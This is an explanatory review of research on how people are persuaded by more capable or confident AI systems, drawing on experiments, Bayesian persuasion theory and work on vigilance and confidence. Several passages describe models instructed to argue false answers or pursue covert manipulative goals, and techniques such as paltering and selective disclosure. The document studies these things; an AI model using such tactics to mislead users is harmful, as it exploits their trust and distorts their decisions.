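# How susceptible people are to persuasion by more capable or more confident AI systems

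## What susceptibility means and how it is measured

Susceptibility to persuasion is the degree to which a person's beliefs or actions change when someone else tries to change them. Decades of psychological research on human speakers have found that the same message persuades people more when its source seems expert, likeable or trustworthy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer source of persuasion. They answer questions about health, money and work, hold long conversations, and will argue for either side of most questions if an operator tells them to. On many subjects they can already supply more information than their users have, and they write far faster. How much they persuade people, and whether much more capable systems would persuade experts, depends partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as being persuaded.

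People cannot simply refuse to be influenced, because they depend heavily on what others tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues note in *Epistemic Vigilance* that this dependence exposes people to error and lies. They propose that humans therefore have a set of mental mechanisms for checking what they hear, which they call "epistemic vigilance". People have long disagreed about how well these checks work. A tradition that runs from ancient Greece to some modern social psychology portrays people as gullible, but Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews the experimental evidence and argues that they are not, or only slightly.

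In this research, the persuader is the party that tries to change someone's views or behavior, and the persuadee is the person whose views or behavior the researchers measure.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes threats of violence. The term covers both rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to reduce the quality of the person's decision. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence for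 exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving reasons that a person can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something quite different. The wider usage fits the evidence better, because most experiments can show that a person changed position but not why. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, study manipulation but call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because a participant who changed position may have responded to a good argument or to an appeal to guilt in the same conversation. They also distinguish efficacy from propensity, which is how often a model tries manipulative tactics, since a model can try them often with little effect.

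Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. People can deceive with true statements as well as with lies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but John will naturally conclude that she has not seen Valentino, when in fact she had a date with him the night before. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this "paltering", the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression, and distinguish it from both telling a falsehood and keeping quiet. Because paltering uses true statements, a count of false claims will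 miss some deception.

What it means for a machine to deceive "on purpose" is contested. Most experiments avoid the question because the researchers supply the purpose. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to argue for an assigned answer and explicitly allowed it to say false things. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal and either told it to use particular manipulative tactics or told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Outside the laboratory, the purpose may belong to a fraudster, a campaign or, conceivably, a system whose training has left it with aims its users do not share. A system that is wrong by accident does not deceive its users, although they may end up with the same false belief.

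### Being right, being capable and sounding confident

People often confuse whether a speaker is right, more capable than the listener, or confident. A speaker is right when their claim is true. They are more capable when they know more, argue better or produce arguments faster, which are separate advantages. "Confident" here means that the speaker sounds sure.

Capability does not guarantee truth, because a capable speaker may have reasons to argue for something false. The model that Jones and colleagues used could answer their questions correctly when prompted to, so its false answers came from its instructions, not from ignorance. Confidence guarantees neither capability nor truth. Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. An adviser who claims to be 90 per cent sure is well calibrated if those claims prove right nine times in ten, and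 badly calibrated if they prove right half the time. A listener who hears a single statement from each kind of adviser cannot tell them apart. Many listeners nevertheless treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. This works well when speakers sound sure mainly when they know the answer, but badly when they sound sure whether or not they know it.

A stronger model may differ from a weaker one in knowledge, speed and tone at once, so if it persuades more people, any of these could be the reason. Some studies separate these factors. Jones and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied only how often its advice was right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, added a condition in which AI systems had to write messages of human length at human speed. They also measured claim density, the number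 of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation, and found that it predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Markers of conviction in the wording did not explain the AI systems' lead in that study.

### The measures

The most common measure is attitude shift. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a persuader, and rate their agreement again. Because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, researchers compare this change with the change in a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control group, which chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject. This removes any effect of simply having a conversation.

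Suppose two groups of 100 people rate a proposal to lower the speed limit in towns, and each group's average is 40. One group then talks to an AI system that argues for the proposal, and the group's average rises to 53. The other, the control group, talks to an AI system about gardening, and its average rises to 43. The first group moved 13 points and the control group 3, so the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the same kind of difference with a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting score and for the issue.

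A shift of 10 percentage points is an average, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. In a group of 100 people, all may have moved by 10 points, or 20 may have moved by 50 while the other 80 did not move. Simon illustrates a 10-point shift with a person who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

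The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group saw. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that leaned towards one side, so the reported effects are what a conversation with the model added to one-sided reading. The researchers report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If one reader in five switches sides after the cards, and one in three switches after the conversation, the odds of switching are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2. The odds ratio is then 2, although the share of people who switched is only about 13 percentage points higher after the conversation.

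Where a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure reliance instead, meaning how often a person adopts an adviser's answer, whether or not it is right. Jones and colleagues asked students 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and answered those again. On the last of the five, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer. Some students would have switched anyway, particularly if they had been guessing, so a raw success rate can overstate the adviser's influence. To correct for this, the researchers calculated a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline ranges from zero for a student who was certain to 50 per cent for one who had no idea.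 If the adviser won over 60 per cent of students with a confidence of 0.2, it would have beaten their baseline of 40 per cent by 20 points.

Judging whether people were wise to rely on an adviser, and not just whether they did, requires the truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. If an adviser persuades people 70% of the time with true answers and 50% of the time with false ones, the truth advantage is 20 percentage points. If the two rates are equal, the listeners are not telling truth from falsehood, however many of them the adviser persuades.

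Asking people to give up money is a harder test of persuasion than asking them to rate their views on a slider. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the people being persuaded a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children, so an effect of 1 pp means an average of one extra penny donated per person. Akbulut and colleagues had participants first state a belief, then gave them a chance to commit in principle (for example, by signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser), and finally let them decide whether to give up or stake some of their bonus. Participants learned only afterwards that the charities and investment funds were fictitious. Fraud records contain much larger losses, by people who had not agreed to take part in a study, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and reported.

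Measuring susceptibility to fraud also requires a figure that experiments rarely need, the share of deceptive approaches that succeed. An experimenter knows how many people heard the pitch, but total fraud losses depend on how many deceptive approaches people receive (exposure), the share that succeed and the average loss each time. If a gang sends a million messages and deceives one recipient in ten thousand, it has 100 victims. If automation lets it send ten million messages with the same success rate, it has 1,000 victims, although nobody has become easier to deceive. A rise in fraud totals could therefore reflect greater susceptibility, greater exposure or both.

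### Openness is not gullibility

None of these measures is enough by itself to measure gullibility. The Conversation's *Why are some people more gullible than others* defines gullibility as a tendency to be easily manipulated into believing something untrue. Under Mercier's narrower definition, strongly gullible people accept harmful messages because they defer more than they should. Both definitions concern what a person accepts, or why, and not only how often the person changes their mind.

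Suppose Anna and Ben each hear ten claims from the same adviser, five true and five false. Anna accepts all five true claims and one false one, while Ben accepts three of each. Their reliance is identical because both accepted six claims. But the adviser's truth advantage, the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims, is 80 points with Anna and zero with Ben. Anna is open to persuasion without being gullible, while Ben did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. A third person who rejected all ten claims would be safe from this adviser but would have learned nothing from it, a drawback that studies of deception can easily overlook.

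Mercier's account of vigilance suggests how somebody like Anna manages it. People compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether the source is competent and well disposed towards them, and evaluate the arguments. But a listener with no background knowledge has little to compare a claim with, and one who meets an adviser only once has no track record to go on. Such a listener may accept a falsehood without being careless, so a low truth advantage shows that people failed to tell true claims from false ones, but not whether they could reasonably have done better.

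Researchers cannot calculate a truth advantage for political attitudes, because there is no established correct answer to whether a government should adopt a policy. They can only check the factual claims used to persuade people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with an automated system that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. A shift of 10 percentage points in favour of a policy may come from people learning something true, believing something false, or a mixture of the two, and the size of the shift does not show which.

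### From the studies to experts and stronger systems

We need three inferences to predict from existing experiments whether an AI system much more capable than today's would talk an experienced doctor, official or engineer into a serious mistake. Each inference could fail independently of the others.

The people being persuaded can range from lay people to experts. In the work by Hackenburg and colleagues they were online volunteers, and the "expert humans" of the title were the debaters and canvassers who did the persuading. Jones and colleagues began with psychology undergraduates, and chose questions on which a comparable group of students had averaged 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Experts might differ from lay people in domain expertise, the knowledge that lets a person check claims in the field under discussion. This is distinct from education and professional standing,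 so a cardiologist who hears an argument about monetary policy has no more of it than most people. El-Sayed and colleagues list domain expertise as one of the factors that affect susceptibility.

Results from present systems may not hold for more capable ones, because every study tests particular models at a particular time. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four studies between October 2025 and May 2026 with six models, and OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. A future system might know more, argue better or produce arguments faster, and a trend in one of these abilities need not carry over to the others. There may also be a limit to how far people can be persuaded, in which case further gains in capability would add little.

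Answers in a study may not predict what people do when acting requires a real sacrifice. Participants lose nothing by moving a slider and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The setting also differs, because researchers pay participants to sit through the conversation, whereas Simon argues that in ordinary life it is hard to get people's attention. On the other hand, a study lasts minutes, while a person may consult the same AI system every day for years.

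## Theory: what a better-informed speaker can do to a careful listener

Careful reasoning does not fully protect a listener from a speaker who controls the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this for a listener who makes no mistakes. She knows what the speaker wants, knows how he gathered his evidence, and applies Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The speaker can still often steer her decision. Psychologists study listeners who do make mistakes, and disagree about how much people check what they hear.

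### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a trial. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever she puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent or more. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome.

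If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty is below her threshold for conviction. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Suppose the tests incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and some of the innocent. The judge cannot tell them apart, but she will convict the whole group as long as at least half of its members are guilty. That leaves room for 30 innocent defendants beside the 30 guilty ones. Since 30 out of 70 is 3/7, the ideal investigation incriminates an innocent person with probability 3/7. In symbols, if *x* is that probability, the judge convicts when

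0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*) ≥ 0.5,

which holds for any *x* up to 3/7. She ends up convicting 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the tests to produce convictions.

The prosecutor cannot raise the judge's average belief in guilt. The judge puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent for the 60 incriminated defendants and at zero for the other 40, which averages to her starting belief of 30 per cent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30). Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit Bayes's rule sets, so a speaker can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the listener's starting belief. The limit also caps the number of convictions. If the judge demanded a 90 per cent chance of guilt, the prosecutor could win at most 0.3/0.9, or one case in three.

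This average is taken over many cases, not over many listeners to the same case. If the evidence for a lower speed limit is strong, every rational listener who hears it may move towards the proposal. An average shift in an experiment on one policy therefore doesn't prove that the participants reasoned badly.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would have been right in 70 cases out of 100 if she had acquitted everyone. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 people, correctly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is again right in 70. But she does not lose by listening either, which is why Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that limited rationality may play a role when persuasion systematically harms its audience.

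The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once her belief in guilt reaches 50 per cent. Stronger belief doesn't help him, so he accepts weaker belief in exchange for convicting some innocent people too. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out that he gains only if she would otherwise acquit. He would also gain nothing on average if she set sentences in exact proportion to her belief in guilt. In this model, a persuader has more to gain from a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, than from a rating on a sliding scale.

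A prosecutor who is better at gathering evidence wins more convictions, but only up to a point. If his best test could raise the chance of guilt no higher than 40 per cent, he would win none. Better tests help him until he wins convictions in 60 of 100 cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication, however eloquent, would win him more against such a judge.

Knowing the listener matters too. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor does not know how many defendants are guilty and sees only that the court convicts 40 per cent. The true rate of guilt is 20 per cent if earlier prosecutors always ran the ideal investigation, since half of the people convicted were then guilty, but 40 per cent if they revealed the truth. A new prosecutor who wrongly assumed 40 per cent would incriminate too many innocent people, and the judge would acquit everybody.

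In the model, a listener's domain expertise is information that the speaker does not control. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge would benefit from even a little extra evidence about an incriminated defendant, since she is exactly undecided. Suppose she has a check of her own that clears one innocent person in three and never clears a guilty one. She would clear 10 of the 30 innocent people the prosecutor incriminates and convict 50 defendants instead of 60. In this example, her expertise protects people only if the prosecutor does not plan for it. If he foresaw the check, he could incriminate 45 innocent people, so that she would clear 15 and still convict 60 defendants.

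### Claims nobody can check and facts that speakers leave out

All of this assumes that the prosecutor commits himself before he knows the result. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, contrasts this with a speaker who sees the facts first and then decides what to disclose. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their assumption roughly fits some real settings. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in major medical journals. Someone who gets advice from a stranger or a chatbot usually has no assurance that the speaker is bound in this way.

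The opposite extreme is what economists, following Crawford and Sobel (1982), call cheap talk, in which a speaker can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows. Suppose the prosecutor just announces whether each defendant is guilty. If the judge convicted on his word, he would call everyone guilty, and she would learn nothing from him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains that the only stable outcome is that she ignores him and always acquits. Cheap talk is informative when interests coincide, as when a friend who wants you to catch a train tells you when it leaves. So a far more capable speaker gains nothing from cheap talk with a listener who knows that their interests conflict, but may gain a great deal from one who wrongly thinks their interests coincide.

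Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) studied a speaker who may leave things out but may not lie. Under the right conditions, a sceptical listener can make him reveal the whole truth. Suppose used cars range in condition from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller has a mechanic's certificate that nobody can forge. A buyer who sees no certificate might at first assume an average car, a 3. Sellers of 4s and 5s would then show their certificates, and the cars without one would average 2. That gives the sellers of 3s a reason to show theirs, which lowers the average again and leads the sellers of 2s to do the same. Only the sellers of 1s stay silent, so the buyer can infer that a car without a certificate is a 1.

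The buyer doesn't need to know anything about cars for this, but he must know that the seller has a certificate and be able to recognise a real one. If he can't tell it from a forgery, the certificate is cheap talk.

If the buyer does not know whether a seller has a certificate, sellers of bad cars can hide their grades. Suppose that 50 of 100 sellers never had their cars inspected, and that these cars average 3. The other 50 have certificates, ten for each grade from 1 to 5. If the sellers of 1s and 2s keep quiet, the 70 cars offered without a certificate average about 2.6. The seller of a 2 then does better by keeping quiet, because the buyer cannot distinguish him from a seller who has no certificate.

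People who do not know a subject are often in this buyer's position. They do not know which studies or counterexamples exist, so they cannot notice that one is missing. A speaker who knows a thousand relevant facts can pick ten true ones that all support the same conclusion, and checking those ten will not expose the selection. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results still hold if the prosecutor may conceal evidence, as long as any claim he makes is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. A listener therefore benefits from knowing what the speaker looked for, as well as what he reports.

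Frechette (2017) classifies the three models by whether listeners can verify a message and whether speakers can commit themselves in advance. In the trial, the judge convicts nobody if the prosecutor can only assert guilt. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants if the prosecutor knows the truth and can either prove guilt or keep silent, and 60 defendants if he can commit in advance to the investigation that best serves him.

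### Why people check what they hear

Real audiences do not always behave like the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician. If the politician is rational, the lobbyist in their model should pay for either a study that reveals everything or no study at all, except in a borderline case where the choice makes no difference. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, though lobbyists may also be able to distort results or may have aims the model leaves out.

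Sperber and colleagues ask why people listen to each other at all. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce an effect, which a falsehood may do just as well. If speakers could deceive at will, listening would not be worth the risk. Because people do keep listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that humans can adjust their trust well enough to make communication worthwhile on average. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that much human honesty results from this vigilance. Sperber and colleagues compare this kind of trust to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide only because everyone is half-consciously watching where the others are going.

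Much of the checking takes little extra effort, because a listener has to call to mind a few related beliefs to understand a remark and notices at once if it conflicts with them. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Since medical training takes many years, you must either trust Lucy less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.

A speaker can get past this check by arguing. If the listener won't take her word for something, she can remind him of things he already accepts and show that her conclusion follows from them. Sperber and colleagues think human reasoning serves mainly to produce and judge such arguments. This works well when people who disagree both want the right answer, because each looks for reasons on one side and scrutinises the other's, but it works badly when nobody takes the opposing side, as is usual when one person consults one adviser.

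A far more capable speaker has two advantages over this kind of vigilance. First, people can recall only a small part of what they know at any moment, so a speaker who knows the objections to a false conclusion can avoid bringing them to mind. The conclusion then fits everything the listener is thinking about. Second, listeners judge a source by its competence and its goodwill, and great ability establishes competence but leaves goodwill as uncertain as before. Sperber and colleagues treat honesty as the main problem partly because other people are generally wrong no more often than we are, which need not be true of a machine.

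They also describe how vigilance fails among humans. People pass on reputations they cannot check, and some religious leaders and gurus gain far more authority than anyone's direct experience supports. When such a figure makes a claim that seems absurd, followers may assume they have misunderstood it. Cross-examination in courts and peer review at scientific journals partly make up for weak individual checks.

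Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are hard to fool. According to the summary in *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, he argues on evolutionary grounds that language could not have developed if dishonest speakers could easily exploit listeners. In a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books review, he calls the resulting mechanisms "open vigilance" because they let people accept most beneficial messages and reject most harmful ones. According to the summary line of his article *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, people tend by default to resist new ideas. On this view, a brilliant stranger with an implausible claim should usually fail unless they have built up trust beforehand or offer arguments that the listener finds sound.

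The evolutionary argument shows at most that listeners did well enough, on average, against other humans. Harkness (2020) reports that Mercier himself sees a difficulty with modern science, because our intuitions about trust evolved among people who knew each other for years and could test ideas against experience, whereas scientific claims come from strangers and often defy common sense. A far more capable AI system could raise the same difficulty on many more subjects. *Book Review*, a critical review of *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people have exaggerated human gullibility but rejects the claim that vigilance makes successful deception rare. Both views could be true, since a listener who is seldom fooled can still be fooled when it matters.

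### Believing by default

According to truth-default theory, first set out at article length in Levine's *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), people believe what others tell them until something prompts them to doubt it. Usually the possibility of a lie does not even occur to them. In *When to believe lies*, Levine imagines a world where nobody can take any statement on trust, so people have to assess every remark and get little done. Because most people are honest most of the time, believing by default usually gives the right result, but it also means people believe lies that arouse no suspicion.

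Levine traces the idea to an experiment he ran with McCornack in 1990. They made some participants suspicious, but those participants still leaned towards believing what they heard. People who know they are taking part in a lie-detection task average 54 per cent accuracy, little better than chance.

Levine also draws on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose evidence Sperber and colleagues dispute. Gilbert's team gave people made-up statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true or false. As the team had predicted, people who were distracted while being told this tended to remember false statements as true, as though belief came first and rejection took extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter,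 such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise a reason for doubt if they were not already watching for one.

Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people have no initial tendency to believe. They weigh whatever information they have by how telling they think it is, and use the same process to reach either verdict. Some online evidence also seems to count against a general default of belief. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites an analysis covering more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But people who have been asked by a researcher to judge whether a claim is true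 are already thinking about deception, so this finding is weak evidence about people who are not on their guard.

Truth-default theory makes the most pessimistic prediction about a far more capable deceiver. To be believed, such a speaker would only need to hide any motive to lie and avoid contradictions and claims that the listener could recognize as false. Even knowing about a motive may not protect people. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged statements about sexual harassment. Learning that the speaker had a motive to lie generally made them less likely to believe the statement, but not when the statement was of high quality. If this holds more widely, warnings about a speaker's motives will help least against the most convincing falsehoods.

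Under this theory, expertise can also help a listener. Thinking carefully improves people's accuracy when the content of a message contains real clues to whether it is true (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*). Domain experts can see clues that others miss, but they need a reason to look, and a trusted adviser may not give them one.

### Refusing arguments one cannot fault

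A listener who cannot judge an argument can refuse to be persuaded by it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019), an essay the blogger Scott Alexander first posted in 2013, defends this policy from his own experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in ways that professional historians reject, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other fringe authors, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now gives him a compelling argument for a new chronology, he will agree that it makes sense but will not change his mind.

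*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* includes a one-line justification from Bayes's rule: if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(convincing case | claim true) / P(convincing case | claim false).

Suppose you give a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. An ordinary speaker can make a convincing case for 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If he convinces you, the odds should rise fourfold, to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. A brilliant speaker can make a convincing case for 95 per cent of claims, whether true or false. His argument will seem at least as good, but the odds should stay at 1 to 9. The truth advantage corresponds to the difference between a speaker's chance of making a convincing case for a true claim and for a false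 one. When that difference is zero, as it is for the brilliant speaker, the argument carries no information about whether the claim is true.

People should therefore be less persuaded by a speaker who can argue either side equally well, even though such a speaker is the hardest to answer. The cheap-talk judge ignores the prosecutor for this reason. But this reasoning applies only to speakers who would have argued for the claim whether or not it was true, so it is no reason to ignore a capable adviser who argues only for what they have good grounds to believe. It also doesn't apply to arguments the listener can check. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a proof whose every step you can verify is evidence that the theorem is true, whoever wrote it.

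The drawback is that someone who ignores arguments for strange conclusions will also ignore the correct ones and keep whatever beliefs they started with. Alexander points out that in some circles the strange belief is that astrology does not work. He thinks people who never learn to ignore such arguments are more likely to fall for pseudohistory or homeopathy, but that only they can discover when something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He calls the habit of ignoring these arguments a "social safety valve" and is glad that some people lack it.

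Alexander suspects that clever people are at particular risk, because they may never have met anyone who could out-argue them and so never learned to distrust a good argument. He cites an unnamed study that found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. That pattern could have other causes, and he mentions himself that engineering may train people to see the world in black and white. His reasoning is still relevant to experts, who are used to trusting their own judgement within their field and are usually right to do so. Part of the dispute over future AI is whether that habit would help them against a system that knows their field better than they do.

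Refusing to weigh arguments also leaves a listener more dependent on choosing the right authority. Alexander can ignore Velikovsky because he trusts the archaeologists. A person who relied on an AI system in the same way could ignore anyone who argued with it, but would have no defence against the system itself.

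## Experiments with confident and deceptive human speakers

Listeners who cannot judge an argument have to judge the speaker instead, and a speaker's confidence is one of the easiest things to notice. Psychologists have used real and invented human speakers to test how much confidence persuades people, what happens when a confident speaker turns out to be wrong, and how well people recognise lies.

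### Following the surer speaker

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers predicted the same direction for each of 24 stocks, but the overconfident one's estimates were 15 percentage points more extreme, so that a 65 per cent chance of a rise became 80 per cent. Each was right about the direction of 18 stocks. The students learned how the stocks had done, yet two thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*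 (2001). Confidence also made the students think that an adviser knew more and had been right more often.

The students may have had a more sensible reason for their choice. Suppose 20 stocks each have a 65 per cent chance of rising, and 13 do. A forecast of 80 per cent was closer to the outcome than one of 65 per cent for those 13 stocks, and further from it for the other seven. A student who counts how often each adviser came closer will therefore favour the overconfident one by 13 to 7, although 65 per cent was exactly the right probability. The students also seem to have had no money at stake, so they had little reason to work this out.

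In Sniezek and Van Swol's *Trust, confidence, and expertise in a judge-advisor system* (2001), advisers expressed the confidence they really felt and earned a reward when the people they advised got the answer right. More confident advice was again more persuasive, but it was also more likely to be correct. Sah and colleagues point out that following the more confident adviser may have been rational in studies of this kind. Price and Stone's experiments are better evidence that confidence persuades people by itself, because their two advisers were right equally often.

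Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other could not see, and on most trials one likeness was good and the other poor. In a pilot study, people working alone with a good likeness chose the right face 73 per cent of the time and were 71 per cent confident when they did. With a poor likeness they did so only 7 per cent of the time, and averaged 38 per cent confidence in their wrong choices. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of who had the better evidence, and partners used it to reach better decisions.

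A later experiment found a similar effect whether partners talked face to face or by instant message. Pulford and colleagues had expected face-to-face pairs to do better because they could see and hear each other. They concluded that people convey confidence mainly through words, and noted that the partner with strong evidence typically suggested an answer first. But both partners earned more if they agreed on the right face. Pulford and colleagues do not expect the heuristic to work when listeners can see that the speaker's interests differ from their own, as when a used-car dealer promises a customer that a car is good for five more years.

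People can also be more confident than their knowledge warrants without faking it. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a demanding mental task and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. In private, those people rated their own performance more highly than the control group rated theirs. A listener looking for signs of pretence may find none in such a speaker. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a similar problem with eyewitnesses. An investigating officer might show a hesitant witness a line-up of only suspects, then tell the witness that they had clearly chosen correctly. By the trial, an honest but mistaken witness could sound certain.

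More confidence does not always make a speaker more credible. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), moderately confident expert witnesses got the highest credibility ratings. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that advisers can seem more expert by expressing less confidence on average and varying it more from one prediction to the next. Varied confidence is a reasonable sign of expertise, because someone who knows a subject usually finds some questions harder than others. But a deceptive speaker could copy that pattern by expressing doubt about small matters and certainty about the one that counts.

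### When a confident speaker is caught out

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied witnesses who make mistakes in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and either did or did not make an error, which was to say that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than he really had. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did.

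In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible, although the new information had nothing to do with the accident. The first experiment had only about a dozen readers for each version, but the second found the same reversal, and so did later work.

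MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on a speaker's confidence until they learn how well it matches the facts, and then judge the speaker by that match. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited speakers whose confidence did not match their accuracy, while children aged five and six considered confidence and accuracy but not whether the two matched.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that the penalty for being confidently wrong helps keep human communication honest. A speaker who sounds sure stakes her reputation on the claim, which gives listeners a reason to accept it. If the claim proves unreliable, she should lose their trust. In their experiments, participants got the same advice from a confident and an unconfident speaker and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice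 turned out to be bad, they came to trust the unconfident speaker more.

Vullioud and colleagues also compared people trusted for sounding confident with people trusted for being competent. After giving bad advice, the confident speakers lost more trust. A highly capable adviser whom people trust for their ability may therefore lose much less trust after an error than one trusted only for sounding confident.

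In experiments reported in *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023), confident speakers who were wrong regained trust if their evidence had been strong, and those who were right lost trust if they had only made a lucky guess from weak evidence. As an example of a reasonable mistake, the paper describes a witness who confidently identifies the wrong person, not knowing that this person has an identical twin who is also a friend of the driver. Listeners are surely right to care about evidence as well as results, but they often have to rely on the speaker's own account of the evidence, and a speaker who argues well can make a bad mistake look reasonable.

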